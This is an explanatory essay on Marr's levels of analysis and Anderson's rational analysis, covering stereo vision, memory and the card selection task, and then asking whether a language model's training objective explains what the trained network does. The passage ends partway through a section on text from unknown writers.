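# Marr's levels and rational analysis: can the problem a trained network solves explain what it does?

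## What do Marr's three levels of analysis distinguish?

Marr's levels of analysis distinguish three questions about any system that processes information, such as a brain or a shop till: what problem it solves and why it solves that one, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. David Marr (1945–1980), a British neuroscientist who studied vision at MIT, set out these questions in a book published after his death. The psychologist John Anderson later built on the first question with a method called rational analysis, which he used to predict behaviour as the best response to a goal and an environment. Whether such explanations work for trained neural networks is an open question, because engineers specify the quantity that training improves, but nobody specifies the procedure that the network ends up using.

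### Where the distinction came from

In *Vision* (1982), Marr recalled how promising the study of single nerve cells had looked. Horace Barlow had found cells in the frog's retina that fire when a small dark disc moves in front of them. A frog that sees such a disc turns and snaps at it, so the cells looked like bug detectors. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges and bars. In 1972 Barlow claimed that a description of what single cells transmit to one another is enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system.

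Marr shared the excitement and had contributed to it. His 1969 theory treated the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, as a memory for motor skills, in which each of 15 million large neurons could learn more than 200 patterns. He later complained that, even if the theory was correct, it did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. It suggested that the arm would need a large, simple memory at some point, but not why, or what to put in it. He had the same worry about the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. Finding one would show that it exists, but not why a brain has such a cell or how to build one from the outputs of simpler cells. He concluded that recordings from neurons and measurements of what people perceive described behaviour but did not explain it.

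Marr found a better model in computer vision. The work began with Edwin Land and John McCann, who asked how a viewer could separate the colour of a surface from variations in the lighting. They relied on the fact that illumination usually changes gradually across a scene, while reflectance often changes sharply at the edge of an object. Filtering out the gradual changes therefore leaves the changes due to the surfaces. Marr came to think this was wrong as an account of human colour vision, but he kept the style of argument.

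The number of levels took some time to settle. Poggio, Marr's main collaborator, recalled that their discussions in the spring of 1976 started from three levels that he and Werner Reichardt had used for the visual system of the fly: cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, their memo of that year, counted four levels, because they separated mechanisms from the hardware that realises them. Marr, in *Representing Visual Information*, spoke of only two. The book has three, and these are the ones that stuck:

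- **The computational level** states what a system computes, and why that is the right thing to compute for the task.
- **The algorithmic level** gives a representation for the input and the output (a set of symbols with rules for using them) and a step-by-step procedure that turns one into the other.
- **The implementation level** describes the neurons, transistors or other parts that carry the procedure out.

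Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, warn against the common mistake of reading Marr's levels of analysis as levels of organisation. Levels of organisation relate parts to wholes, as a cell is part of a retina. Marr's levels are three descriptions of the same whole device, so an algorithm is not part of a computation.

### The cash register

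Marr's worked example is the till at a supermarket checkout. It adds: it takes the pair (3, 4) to 7. But why should a till add prices, and not multiply them? Marr answered with rules that shoppers already accept:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as the something alone: 0 + *a* = *a*.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference: *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*.
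- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference: (*a* + *b*) + *c* = *a* + (*b* + *c*).
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing: *a* + (−*a*) = 0.

These four equations don't uniquely define addition, although Marr called it a mathematical theorem that they do. They define a commutative group, and other operations on prices satisfy them too. For example, a till that charged the cube root of the sum of the cubed prices would obey all four, and would charge about £1.26 for two items at £1 each. (The shopper's version of the rule about piles does exclude this till, but only because the shopper adds the two payments together.) If prices come in whole pence, it is enough to add the condition that a one-penny item always raises the bill by one penny, because the grouping rule then forces ordinary addition. So the method still works,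 but even in this simple case the constraints that came to mind allowed more than one function.

None of this depends on how the numbers are written. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and the till's designer has to pick one. The choice matters because each notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is very hard in Roman numerals. With Arabic numerals, the till can add the rightmost digits first and carry whenever a column exceeds 9. Other procedures give the same totals, and some are faster or more tolerant of small errors in the data.

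The same algorithm can also run on different hardware. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the till's transistors. Marr's favourite example was a machine that never lost at tic-tac-toe, which W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman had built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set.

### Two eyes, and a world with surfaces

The rules of shopping are conventions, so Marr's cash register example doesn't show where constraints come from when nobody has agreed on any. For perception, Marr took them from physics. Work on binocular vision did much to shape the idea of a computational theory, as his former student Shimon Ullman wrote in the foreword to the reissue of *Vision*.

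Each eye receives a slightly different image. The difference in an object's position between the two images, its disparity, is larger for near objects than for far ones, so a system that can measure disparities can work out depth. To measure them, it must first match each mark in the left image with the corresponding mark in the right. Four dots in each image allow sixteen pairs, of which only four are correct, and the system can't rule out the other twelve from the images alone. People can still find the correct matches. Bela Julesz used a computer to generate pairs of random dot patterns that look like noise to either eye alone, but when each eye views its own pattern, people see a square floating in front of the background.

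Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, gave two rules that make the problem tractable, each based on a physical fact. The uniqueness rule allows each item in an image at most one disparity, because the item is a mark on a physical object, which can be in only one place at a time. The continuity rule requires disparity to vary smoothly almost everywhere, because matter holds together and boundaries take up only a small part of an image. If each of the four dots has a partner, uniqueness leaves 24 complete pairings, and continuity favours those that put neighbouring dots at similar depths.

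Whether the two rules produce correct pairings depends on physical facts about the world. Shagrir and Bechtel (2014) argue in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* that philosophers have neglected the "why" in Marr's scheme. They imagine a world of objects with spiky surfaces, where depth jumps almost everywhere. Even if nothing inside the head were different, a visual system that applied the same two rules in that world might find no pairing that satisfies them. If it did find one, there would be no reason to expect the pairing to be correct.

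In his best-known comparison, Marr wrote that nobody could work out how birds fly by examining feathers alone, and that neurons alone will not explain perception either. Feathers and wing shapes make sense only to someone who already understands aerodynamics. He was thinking of certain cells in the retina that respond to light in a small circular patch, where one region excites the cell and another inhibits it. Wiring explains how the cells come to respond this way, but Marr used the mathematics of detecting sharp changes in an image to explain why the patches have that shape.

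### Is the computational level only a mathematical function?

Philosophers have also used the retina to debate what a computational-level theory contains. On Marr's account, the retina starts with an array of light intensities, *I*(*x*, *y*), blurs it with a bell-shaped filter *G*, and takes a second derivative, which gives ∇²*G* ∗ *I*. This quantity passes through zero where intensity changes most steeply, so its zero-crossings mark sharp changes in the light. This computation is the "what" of the theory, and the "why" is that sharp changes in the light often occur at the boundaries of objects.

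Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, argues that recognising a system as computing a well-understood mathematical function already explains something about it. She is responding to philosophers who hold that a model of a mental capacity explains only to the extent that it reveals the causal parts of a mechanism. If a theorist recognises that a system is computing integration, for example, they can predict its outputs for inputs that nobody has tried. This explanatory power comes from the function's generality. The function is the same mathematical object whether it is computed in an eye, an arm or a machine that doesn't process light, and its description doesn't mention any environment.

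Shagrir and Bechtel object that such a description cannot explain why computing this function amounts to detecting edges. Their clearest illustration comes from eye movements. A network in the brainstem receives signals that code the velocity of the eye and produces signals that code its position. It does so by integrating, that is, by accumulating the velocity signals over time. The eye itself obeys the same relation:

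position now = starting position + ∫ velocity d*t*

For Bechtel and Shagrir, this match explains why the network integrates rather than multiplies or factorises, because position is the integral of velocity in the thing the network controls. The match also helped researchers discover the function, since they already knew how velocity and position relate. Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on computational-level theories*, had already made the general claim that we explain why a function suits a task by showing that relations among the representing cells resemble mathematical relations outside the network.

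Rumana proposes a looser connection, in which a mechanism suits its task because its properties satisfy all the constraints the task imposes. The cash register seems to fit this version better, because no process in the shop combines prices before the register does. Addition therefore has nothing to mirror, and the rules are only conditions that an acceptable bill must meet.

The two camps agree more about what Marr's top level contains than their exchanges suggest. Egan grants that computing ∇²*G* ∗ *I* would help an organism to see only in some environments, that an explanation of seeing therefore needs facts about the environment, and that Marr's top level includes such facts. The remaining disagreement is narrower and concerns representation. Egan treats talk of what the inner states represent as a useful but optional gloss on the theory. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*,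 holds that what the states represent helps to determine which mathematical function the system computes.

Marr's own text favours a computational level with two halves: what is computed and why. He called the question of why the till adds the "other half of this level of explanation", and he refused to call zero-crossings edges without a justification for doing so. Including the why is also useful in practice, because in the spiky world depth perception could fail while the stereo function stayed exactly the same, and we could not predict that failure from a theory that described only the function.

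### How independent are the levels?

Marr described the three levels as "coupled, but only loosely". There is a wide choice at each level, and many of the issues at one have little to do with the other two. His work on stereo vision supports this, because the algorithm changed while the computational theory stayed the same. He and Poggio published one matching algorithm in 1976 and another in 1979. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use the first, and gave the best evidence that it uses something roughly like the second.

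One therefore cannot infer the algorithm from the problem alone, and Marr did not claim otherwise. He claimed that an algorithm is likely to be easier to understand through the problem it solves than through the hardware that runs it, which is advice about where to start. He looked mainly to experiments on perception for evidence about algorithms, because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or given too little information.

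Marr also thought hardware mattered. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, because biological wires are easy to make and can grow in three dimensions, whereas a conventional computer has comparable numbers of connections and logic gates. Procedures that do many things at once therefore suit brains better than such computers. Some phenomena also need to be explained by the physical mechanism, such as the afterimage that follows a stare at a light bulb. A neural circuit with two stable states must be part of the explanation for the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, but few people would accept an account that left out the two equally plausible solid shapes the drawing could depict.

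Keeping the levels apart also answers some bad objections. Terry Winograd had criticised Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar because nobody could run it on a computer. Marr thought this criticism was mistaken because Chomsky had specified what the structure of an English sentence is, and how a listener recovers that structure is a separate question that also needs an answer.

The weakest part of the scheme is how one finds the problem. Poggio wrote in 1981 that general knowledge of the physical world is enough, for instance that most objects are solid and that only one can occupy a given place at a time. Shagrir and Bechtel think this makes the task sound far too easy. Researchers had to investigate to discover that a diving gannet can judge how soon it will hit the water from the rate at which an image expands. Studying the mechanism can also change how the problem is stated. Marr defined the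 task of vision as finding out what is where. Later work on the brain separated a pathway that identifies objects from another that, on one influential account, picks out possibilities for action, so "vision" turned out to cover at least two tasks. A theorist who starts from the problem needs some way to notice that the first statement of it was wrong.

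## How does rational analysis explain human behaviour?

John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon University set out rational analysis in 1990. It adds to Marr's scheme a procedure for testing a proposed description of the problem against data and revising it if the test fails.

### Why Anderson started from the environment

After building ACT*, a theory of the mind's machinery, Anderson began to doubt that experiments on behaviour could ever confirm such a theory. He argued in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990) that infinitely many mechanisms compute the same function from inputs to outputs, so "identifying the behavioral function will not identify the mechanism". For example, one memory system might check its contents one at a time, starting with the most promising, while another might check everything at once and give the promising items more resources. The two could recall the same facts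 at the same speeds, so a psychologist who measured only recall could not tell them apart.

He therefore proposed to study what is outside the head and work out what the best behaviour would be. Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, list his six steps:

1. State exactly what goal the mental capacity serves.
2. Describe in mathematical terms the surroundings that it has adapted to.
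3. Assume as little as possible about the limits on mental computation.
4. Work out which behaviour would best achieve the goal in those surroundings and within those limits.
5. Compare the predictions with the evidence.
6. Repeat, refining the theory each time.

The goal and the environment correspond to the "what" and the "why" of Marr's computational level. But Reijula points out in *How could a rational analysis model explain?* that Marr gave no systematic account of how to construct a theory at that level. Anderson's fourth step makes the theory predictive, because the theorist must commit to a particular pattern of behaviour before comparing it with data. Marr took his rules for matching the images in two eyes from the physics of solid objects, whereas Anderson mostly describes the environment by how often things happen and what tends to happen with them.

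In *Is human cognition adaptive?*, Anderson (1991) applied the method to memory, categorisation, causal inference and problem solving. Each time, he assumed that people maximise the expected gain minus the mental effort required. Biologists had already explained how animals search for food in this way, by working out the best search for a given distribution of food. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts their work among the method's forerunners.

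### Bayes' rule

People are usually uncertain about their environment, so the best behaviour depends on how they should learn from evidence. Most rational analyses answer this with Bayes' rule:

P(*H* | *D*) = P(*D* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*D*)

P(*H*) is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis *H* before seeing the data *D*. P(*H* | *D*) is the posterior, its probability after seeing them. P(*D* | *H*) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(*D*) is the average of that probability over all hypotheses, each weighted by its prior.

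Here is a small case with invented numbers. One in ten of the people in an address book are regular correspondents, who write on half of all days. The others are occasional correspondents, who write on one day in twenty. Someone from the address book writes today. The prior probability that this person is a regular is 0.1, and the posterior is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53

Today's message raises the chance that the same person writes tomorrow, averaged over the two possibilities, from just under 0.10 to about 0.29. If ten days of silence follow, the probability that the person is a regular falls to about 0.002 by Bayes' rule, and the chance of a message the next day falls to about 0.05. In this example, a recent message makes another more likely even though nobody's habits have changed, because it is evidence about which kind of correspondent sent it.

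### Memory

Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, argued that human memory can be rational even though people forget things they later want. Any system that manages a vast store must sometimes fail to retrieve an item, because keeping everything within reach would take too many resources. The best it can do is make the items a person is most likely to need the easiest to retrieve.

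Let *p* be the probability that a person needs a particular memory now, *G* the gain from retrieving it successfully, and *C* the cost of considering it. Suppose the search starts with the most probable item and works down. An item is worth considering as long as *pG* is greater than *C*. If *G* is 10 and *C* is 0.2 (both invented numbers), the search stops when *p* falls below 0.02. An item with a probability of 0.05 has an expected gain of 0.5 and is worth considering, but one with a probability of 0.01 has an expected gain of only 0.1. Every later item is even less likely to be needed, so the search should end there, even if the wanted fact is further down.

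The hard part is to estimate *p*. Anderson assumed that it depends on the current context and on the item's history of use. To represent the history, he adapted a model of library loans, in which some books are more popular than others and a book's popularity can rise and fall. Two reviewers of *The Adaptive Character of Thought*, an economist and a cognitive psychologist, objected that he got roughly the right forgetting curve only by carefully tuning an extended version of this model. Herbert Simon also objected that the predictions depended on auxiliary assumptions about the environment.

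Anderson and Schooler responded by measuring the environment. They couldn't follow people around and record every demand on their memories, so they used three substitutes:

- **Newspaper headlines.** They took 730 days of *New York Times* headlines from 1986 and 1987. When a word such as "Qaddafi" appears, a reader has to recall what it refers to in order to decide whether to read the article.
- **Speech to children.** Each word that an adult says to a child is a demand on the child to recall its meaning.
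- **Electronic mail.** They took the messages that Anderson received between March 1985 and December 1989. Each one was a demand to recall something about its sender.

For each source, they looked at a window of 100 days (or 100 utterances, for speech) and asked how well it predicted what would appear on the next day (or in the next utterance). A word that had appeared in the headlines on 20 of the past 100 days had about a 20 per cent chance of appearing the next day. The corresponding figures were about 15 per cent for speech and 18 per cent for mail, where new words and new senders turned up more often.

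Anderson and Schooler also found an effect of recency. The odds that an item would return, *p*/(1 − *p*), fell as a power of the time since its last appearance. The exponents were 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for mail, so each doubling of the delay cut the odds by roughly 40 to 44 per cent. The odds dropped quickly at first and then more and more slowly. An exponential decline, which removes the same share every day, did not fit any of the three sources.

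Human forgetting has the same shape. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited for between 20 minutes and 31 days, and recorded how much effort he saved when he learned them again. A power function fits his results well:

savings (per cent) = 47.56 × (delay in hours)<sup>−0.126</sup>

On this curve the saving is about 48 per cent after an hour, 32 per cent after a day and 21 per cent after 31 days. Practice curves are also close to power functions. So is the relation between how often an item has appeared and the odds that it will appear again, except for a few items that appeared on more than half of the days.

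The curves match only in shape, because Ebbinghaus's exponent of 0.126 is much smaller than the exponents in the environment. Anderson and Schooler did not expect the exponents to agree. They reasoned that if a few memories have high odds of being needed and most have odds close to zero, in the skewed pattern that also describes word frequencies and firm sizes, then the number of items ahead of a given memory in the queue is a power function of its odds. A power function in the environment therefore produces a power function in recall time, but usually with a different exponent. They gave a similar argument for the odds of recall, which relies on random noise around the stopping point. The reviewers objected to the noise because Anderson had derived the best rule for a noiseless system and never checked that it was still the best once he added noise.

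Spacing is a harder test, because no single forgetting curve predicts it. People who study an item twice do better on an immediate test if the two sessions were close together, but better on a much later test if the sessions were far apart. Anderson and Schooler looked at headline words that appeared exactly twice in 100 days and found the same reversal in how likely the words were to appear again. They also found it in speech and mail. They explain it by suggesting that some items are volatile. A name that appeared twice in one week and then vanished for two months probably belonged to a story that is now over, while a name that appeared twice at a long interval is more likely to come back. They claim only that whatever memory does "parallels a correct statistical inference", not that it carries out statistical calculations.

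The correlation between headlines and forgetting could still be a coincidence. In an experiment that Chater and Oaksford describe, R. B. Anderson and colleagues changed the environment by varying how likely a memory test was after each delay. Participants memorised strings of digits, held them for 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds, and were then tested on only some trials. In some conditions, a longer delay made a test more likely. The forgetting curves shifted towards the new probabilities but did not match them exactly. This is better evidence than the headlines because the theory predicted the effect of an intervention, which existing accounts of memory mechanisms did not.

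Other results fit the theory less well. Lael Schooler tested how recency (the time since last use) and context combine, and found that recency mattered more, relative to context, than it would in a memory perfectly matched to the environment. *Recency and Context*, which extended the headline study, reported four experiments with results inconsistent with the theory's assumption that recency and context are independent. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the early databases were also too small to give quantitative predictions for experiments, and later work with Twitter messages and Reddit comments led to changes in the model.

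Schooler blamed the mismatch on the mechanisms that carry out retrieval. That is reasonable, but it brings back the difficulty Anderson was trying to escape. The reviewers had already pointed out that assumptions about serial search or limited short-term memory are assumptions about mechanism, and that behavioural evidence may be unable to settle them. So the third step has to stay minimal if the method is to keep its main advantage. Anderson did not give up on mechanisms, however. He built the memory analysis into ACT-R, the successor to ACT*, where it determines how strongly each memory is activated.

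### The card selection task

Reasoning had an agreed standard of correctness, which memory lacked before Anderson proposed one. People appeared to fall badly short of that standard in a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. An experimenter shows a participant four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces are A, K, 2 and 7. The participant has to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

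The rule has the form "if *p*, then *q*", and only a card with *p* on one side and not-*q* on the other can break it. The logically correct choice is therefore to turn the A, which might have an odd number on the back, and the 7, which might have a vowel. The 2 cannot break the rule whatever is on its other side. In the results that Oaksford and Chater (1994) cite in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, only 4 per cent of participants chose the A and the 7, while 46 per cent chose the A and the 2, 33 per cent chose the A alone, and 7 per cent chose the A, the 2 and the 7.

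The logical standard came from Karl Popper's view that experiments can refute a general law but never confirm it. Oaksford and Chater replaced it with a Bayesian one. They assumed that participants want to know whether *q* always follows *p* or the two are unrelated. A participant who thinks these hypotheses equally likely has one bit of uncertainty, the same amount as in the toss of a fair coin. The value of turning a card is the expected reduction in this uncertainty. To calculate it, one uses Bayes' rule to find how much uncertainty would remain after seeing each of the two possible backs, averages these amounts according to how likely each back is, and subtracts the average from the initial uncertainty.

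Oaksford and Chater's everyday example is the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick. The four cards represent four people: one who has eaten tripe, one who hasn't, one who feels sick and one who feels well. The table applies their formulas to invented numbers. In the "rare" column, one person in ten eats tripe, and one in ten of those who don't feels sick. In the "common" column, both figures are one in two.

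| Whom to ask | Card | Expected gain in bits, rare | Expected gain in bits, common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who has eaten tripe | *p* (A) | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Someone who feels sick | *q* (2) | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Someone who feels well | not-*q* (7) | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Someone who has not eaten tripe | not-*p* (K) | 0 | 0 |

When eating tripe and feeling sick are both rare, questioning a person who feels well reveals little. Most people have not eaten tripe, so the answer will almost certainly be "no" whether or not tripe causes sickness. Questioning a person who feels sick is more informative, because about 53 per cent of sick people will have eaten tripe if it causes sickness, and only 10 per cent if it doesn't. When both are common, the person who feels well becomes the more informative of the two, and the Bayesian recommendation is the same as the logical one.

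Oaksford and Chater's explanation therefore depends on their rarity assumption, that people by default treat the properties mentioned in a rule as rare. The 2 is more worth turning than the 7 when the probability of *p* is below roughly 0.4 and that of *q* is below roughly 0.25. The cards then rank in the order A, 2, 7, K. If turning a card takes some effort, participants should work down this ranking until they decide to stop. They should therefore turn the A alone, the A and the 2, or the A, the 2 and the 7, and 86 per cent of the participants made one of these three choices.

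This result is impressive for a model that treats the supposed mistake as sensible, but the model has weaker support than the memory analysis because nobody measured how rare the relevant properties are. Oaksford and Chater argued for rarity on general grounds, for instance that most things are not falling or clanging at any given moment. They also acknowledged that a good fit shows that people are rational only if the model describes the environment correctly.

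The rarity assumption also predicts that choices should change when the properties are common. Chater and Oaksford report that experiments have confirmed this, while Reijula describes the findings as inconclusive. Jonathan Evans and David Over argued that the model's measure of information was wrong as a standard of good reasoning and that the model could not account for some published data. Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. Oaksford and Chater answered Evans and Over in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996) with an equivalent measure and a modified model, and rejected Laming's analysis. A later review, *Optimal data selection*, concluded that some version of the model still gives the best account of the task.

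Reijula points out that a follower of Popper can see the same choices as ordinary mistakes, because he thinks the participants' task was to look for a counterexample. Oaksford and Chater think the task was to reduce uncertainty. They disagree about the goal in Anderson's first step, and neither the percentages alone nor more data of the same kind would settle that.

### Why expect people to behave optimally?

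A rational analysis predicts behaviour only if people come close to the best response, so that assumption needs justification. Anderson appealed to natural selection, writing that cognition is "optimized to its environment by evolution". But natural selection supports a weaker claim than he needed because, as Reijula notes, a trait can spread if it does better than the available alternatives, even if much better designs are possible.

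Like evolution, learning can fit behaviour to an environment, and Chater and Oaksford do not commit to either source. The digit experiment suggests that learning plays a part, since participants adjusted to test probabilities that the experimenters had just made up. Evolution may have given people the ability to adjust, but it cannot have produced the particular curves.

Chater and Oaksford are also wary of evolutionary explanations. When the rule in the selection task is a social norm, such as "if you drink beer, you must be over 18", people do tend to make the logically correct choice and check the beer drinker and the under-age customer. Some evolutionary psychologists attribute this to a specialised ability to reason about social rules, which they think evolved because such rules mattered to our ancestors. Chater and Oaksford reply that using a norm changes the task and its best answer,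 which is enough to explain the change in behaviour without appealing to evolutionary history.

Even strong pressure to perform well would not guarantee that people's behaviour resembles the optimum. Chater and Oaksford give the example of a traveller who has to visit a set of towns by the shortest route. Many routes are almost as short as the best one but visit the towns in quite different orders, so knowing the best route would be little help in predicting which good route a traveller takes. In other cases nobody can compute the optimum. Anderson's own analysis of categorisation ran into this problem, because there are too many ways to divide a set of objects into categories. He used a shortcut that puts each new object into the most probable category and never reconsiders, which the reviewers thought too rigid to be adaptive. Resource-rational analysis, a later extension of the method,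 includes the time and effort of computation in what people optimise.

Evolution and learning are also limited as a justification because neither has an explicit objective. Natural selection favours traits that help organisms leave descendants, but this does not tell us whether someone looking at four cards wants to refute a rule or learn whether two properties are connected. The theorist has to infer the goal, often from the same behaviour it is supposed to explain, which is one reason critics say that rational analyses can fit anything. Reijula argues that the best evidence of optimality in a particular task would be that people's behaviour keeps following the predicted optimum as the environment varies widely, but he finds that existing models have rarely been tested this way.

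## What do the goal, the environment and the levels become in a trained network?

Engineers have to write down a neural network's training objective before they train it, so nobody has to infer the objective from behaviour. This removes one weakness of rational analysis but raises the question of whether the objective, which is a target for the training process, is also a good description of what the finished network does.

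### How training works

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. A large language model has billions of weights, which start out random.

The input to a language model is text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or parts of words). For example, one common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The output is a probability for each token that might come next.

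During training, the model predicts each token of a passage from the tokens before it. The loss measures how bad the predictions were. Language models use log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.61 for 0.01. A program then calculates the gradient, which shows how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new passages.

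A toy model with a single weight *w* shows the effect. Suppose it predicts only the probability that "tea" follows "a cup of", given by *q* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*w*</sup>). If *w* is 0, the prediction is 0.5. When "tea" comes next, the slope of the loss is *q* − 1, or −0.5. Moving *w* against the slope by one tenth of its size raises *w* to 0.05 and the prediction to 0.512. When another word comes next, the slope is *q*, or 0.5, and a step by the same rule lowers the prediction to 0.488.

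If "tea" follows 70 per cent of the time, the upward steps outnumber the downward ones and the forecast rises. The average slope is 0.7(*q* − 1) + 0.3*q* = *q* − 0.7, so the forecast stops rising at about 0.7, even though no programmer put that number into the model. In a real language model the same weights are used in every context, so a step that improves the forecast about tea can make many others worse.

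### Anderson's three factors

Anderson described the problem a mind solves in terms of its goal, its environment and its computational limits. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) match each of these to a part of a machine-learning system. The goal becomes the training task, which for language models is next-token prediction. The environment becomes the training distribution, in this case text from the Internet, including computer code. The limits become the architecture, which determines how the units connect and what calculations they can do.

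One argument for the approach compares two related kinds of bird. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds and have to find them again months later. Scrub jays depend much less on stored seeds and do worse on tests of spatial memory. The problem each species had to solve explains the difference.

A body or a mind can also carry traces of a problem it no longer faces, and McCoy and colleagues give an example for each factor. The mammalian skeleton evolved for walking on four legs, and human backs ache partly because that task has changed. A taste for fatty food was useful when such food was scarce, but the environment has changed. The blind spot is a result of architecture, because the optic nerve leaves the eye through the retina. They expected similar traces in language models, and used the training task to predict which errors the models would make on other tasks.

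The architecture matters because it limits the available solutions. Keller and Eisenmann explain that the recurrent network, an older design, reads text in order and stores what it has read in a fixed-length list of numbers. By the end of a novel, it has had to compress or overwrite details from the early chapters. The transformer, the design behind current language models, processes the whole input at once and can connect distant passages directly. If engineers trained one network of each kind on the same text, the two would share a goal and an environment, but their best responses would differ. Unlike Anderson, who could not observe the limits of a mind, an engineer can read a network's limits from its code, although it takes more work to find out which computations a given design makes easy.

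The goal is the weakest match. The training program uses the loss to adjust the weights, but the finished model doesn't calculate a loss when it answers a question. Calling next-token prediction the model's goal therefore means proposing that training has shaped the model to do it well. Many models are also later trained on other objectives. McCoy and colleagues left these out because next-token prediction takes up much more of the training, and they conjectured that it does more to shape the model's basic nature.

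### The learning process and the network it produces

Marr's questions apply both to the learning process, which takes in data and produces weights, and to the trained network, which takes in text and produces probabilities. "The algorithmic level" can therefore mean either gradient descent or whatever procedure the network uses to turn text into probabilities.

In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) mean the first. One of their cases is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. Its goal at the computational level is to choose actions that maximize reward. They place Q-learning at the algorithmic level. Q-learning is a rule for improving estimates of the reward that each action will eventually bring. The implementation level contains the network's architecture and the training program's settings.

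This division helps sort out arguments about such programs. Critics complained that DQN does not really know what a ball or a paddle is. Hamrick and Mohamed point out that this could mean either that the goal should have included discovering objects or that this type of network is a poor way to represent them. The first complaint has nothing to do with neural networks, and answering the second will not satisfy a critic who meant the first.

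But none of this describes what the network has learned. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, apply the levels to the trained model instead. They note that without a way to interpret the network's internals, the result is trivial, because the representations are lists of numbers and the algorithm is the sequence of multiplications and additions that turns input into output. The same description would fit two transformers of the same design even if one had learned French and the other chess. They therefore turn to research that tries to determine what the lists of numbers represent and which procedure the arithmetic carries out.

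For a language model, the two readings look like this:

| Level | The learning process | The trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Find weights that give a low loss | Predict the next token from the text so far |
| Algorithmic | Gradient descent | A learned procedure that nobody wrote down |
| Implementation | The training code and the computers that run it | The weights and units |

A rational analysis of a language model uses the top left cell, which engineers know for certain, as evidence for the top right cell. Anderson made the same kind of inference from natural selection to the mind. For a language model, the inference depends on how well training has worked.

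Even when theorists agree to study the trained network, they can disagree about where one level ends and the next begins. *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* (Angelou, 2025) calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models, because theorists can usually choose where to draw the lines and must argue for their choice. Keller and Eisenmann treat the transformer's matrix multiplications as the algorithm and the computer's logic gates as the physical substrate. On that division, we understand both lower levels very well, so it is puzzling that we still can't predict what the models will do. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts the weights and units at the implementation level and looks for the algorithm in what the network has learned. This second division is more useful for testing rational analysis because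 it leaves the learned procedure to be discovered.

Confusing the levels can also lead to mistakes in psychology. Some researchers predict how long readers spend on a word from its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, and they take the probability from a language model. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) objects that anyone who picks a model because its values fit human data has chosen a particular algorithmic implementation, not a computational-level theory. The style of a description doesn't determine its level. According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), rules and symbols can correctly describe the problem a network solves, such as producing valid computer code, even if the network uses nothing like them internally.

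### What next-token prediction rewards

The toy model settled at the true frequency, and this is a general property of log loss. Suppose that a word follows with probability *p* and the model forecasts *q*. The expected loss is

*L*(*q*) = −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

The slope of the expected loss is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/*q*, which is zero only when *q* = *p*. The slope is negative below that point and positive above it, so the expected loss is lowest there. For a word that follows 70 per cent of the time, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.611. A forecast of 0.9 has a lower loss when the word follows but a much higher loss when it doesn't, so its expected loss is 0.765. A forecast of 0.5, which is too cautious, has an expected loss of 0.693.

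A different scoring rule would reward different behaviour. If the program only counted how often the model's most probable word was right, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 would score the same, and training would not reward the model for distinguishing a likely word from a near certainty. The choice of log loss is therefore part of the problem the network solves, just as Anderson's assumptions about gains and costs were part of his.

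The result also holds for a whole vocabulary. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) writes the excess loss, the amount by which a model does worse than the best possible forecaster, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single token, this is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible next tokens. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every forecast equals the true probability. In the example, the forecast of 0.9 has an excess loss of about 0.154. The remaining 0.611 of its loss comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, which training cannot remove.

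### Text from unknown sources

The true probability depends on everything the model has already read. Internet text comes from millions of writers, usually unidentified, and earlier words are evidence about who is writing.

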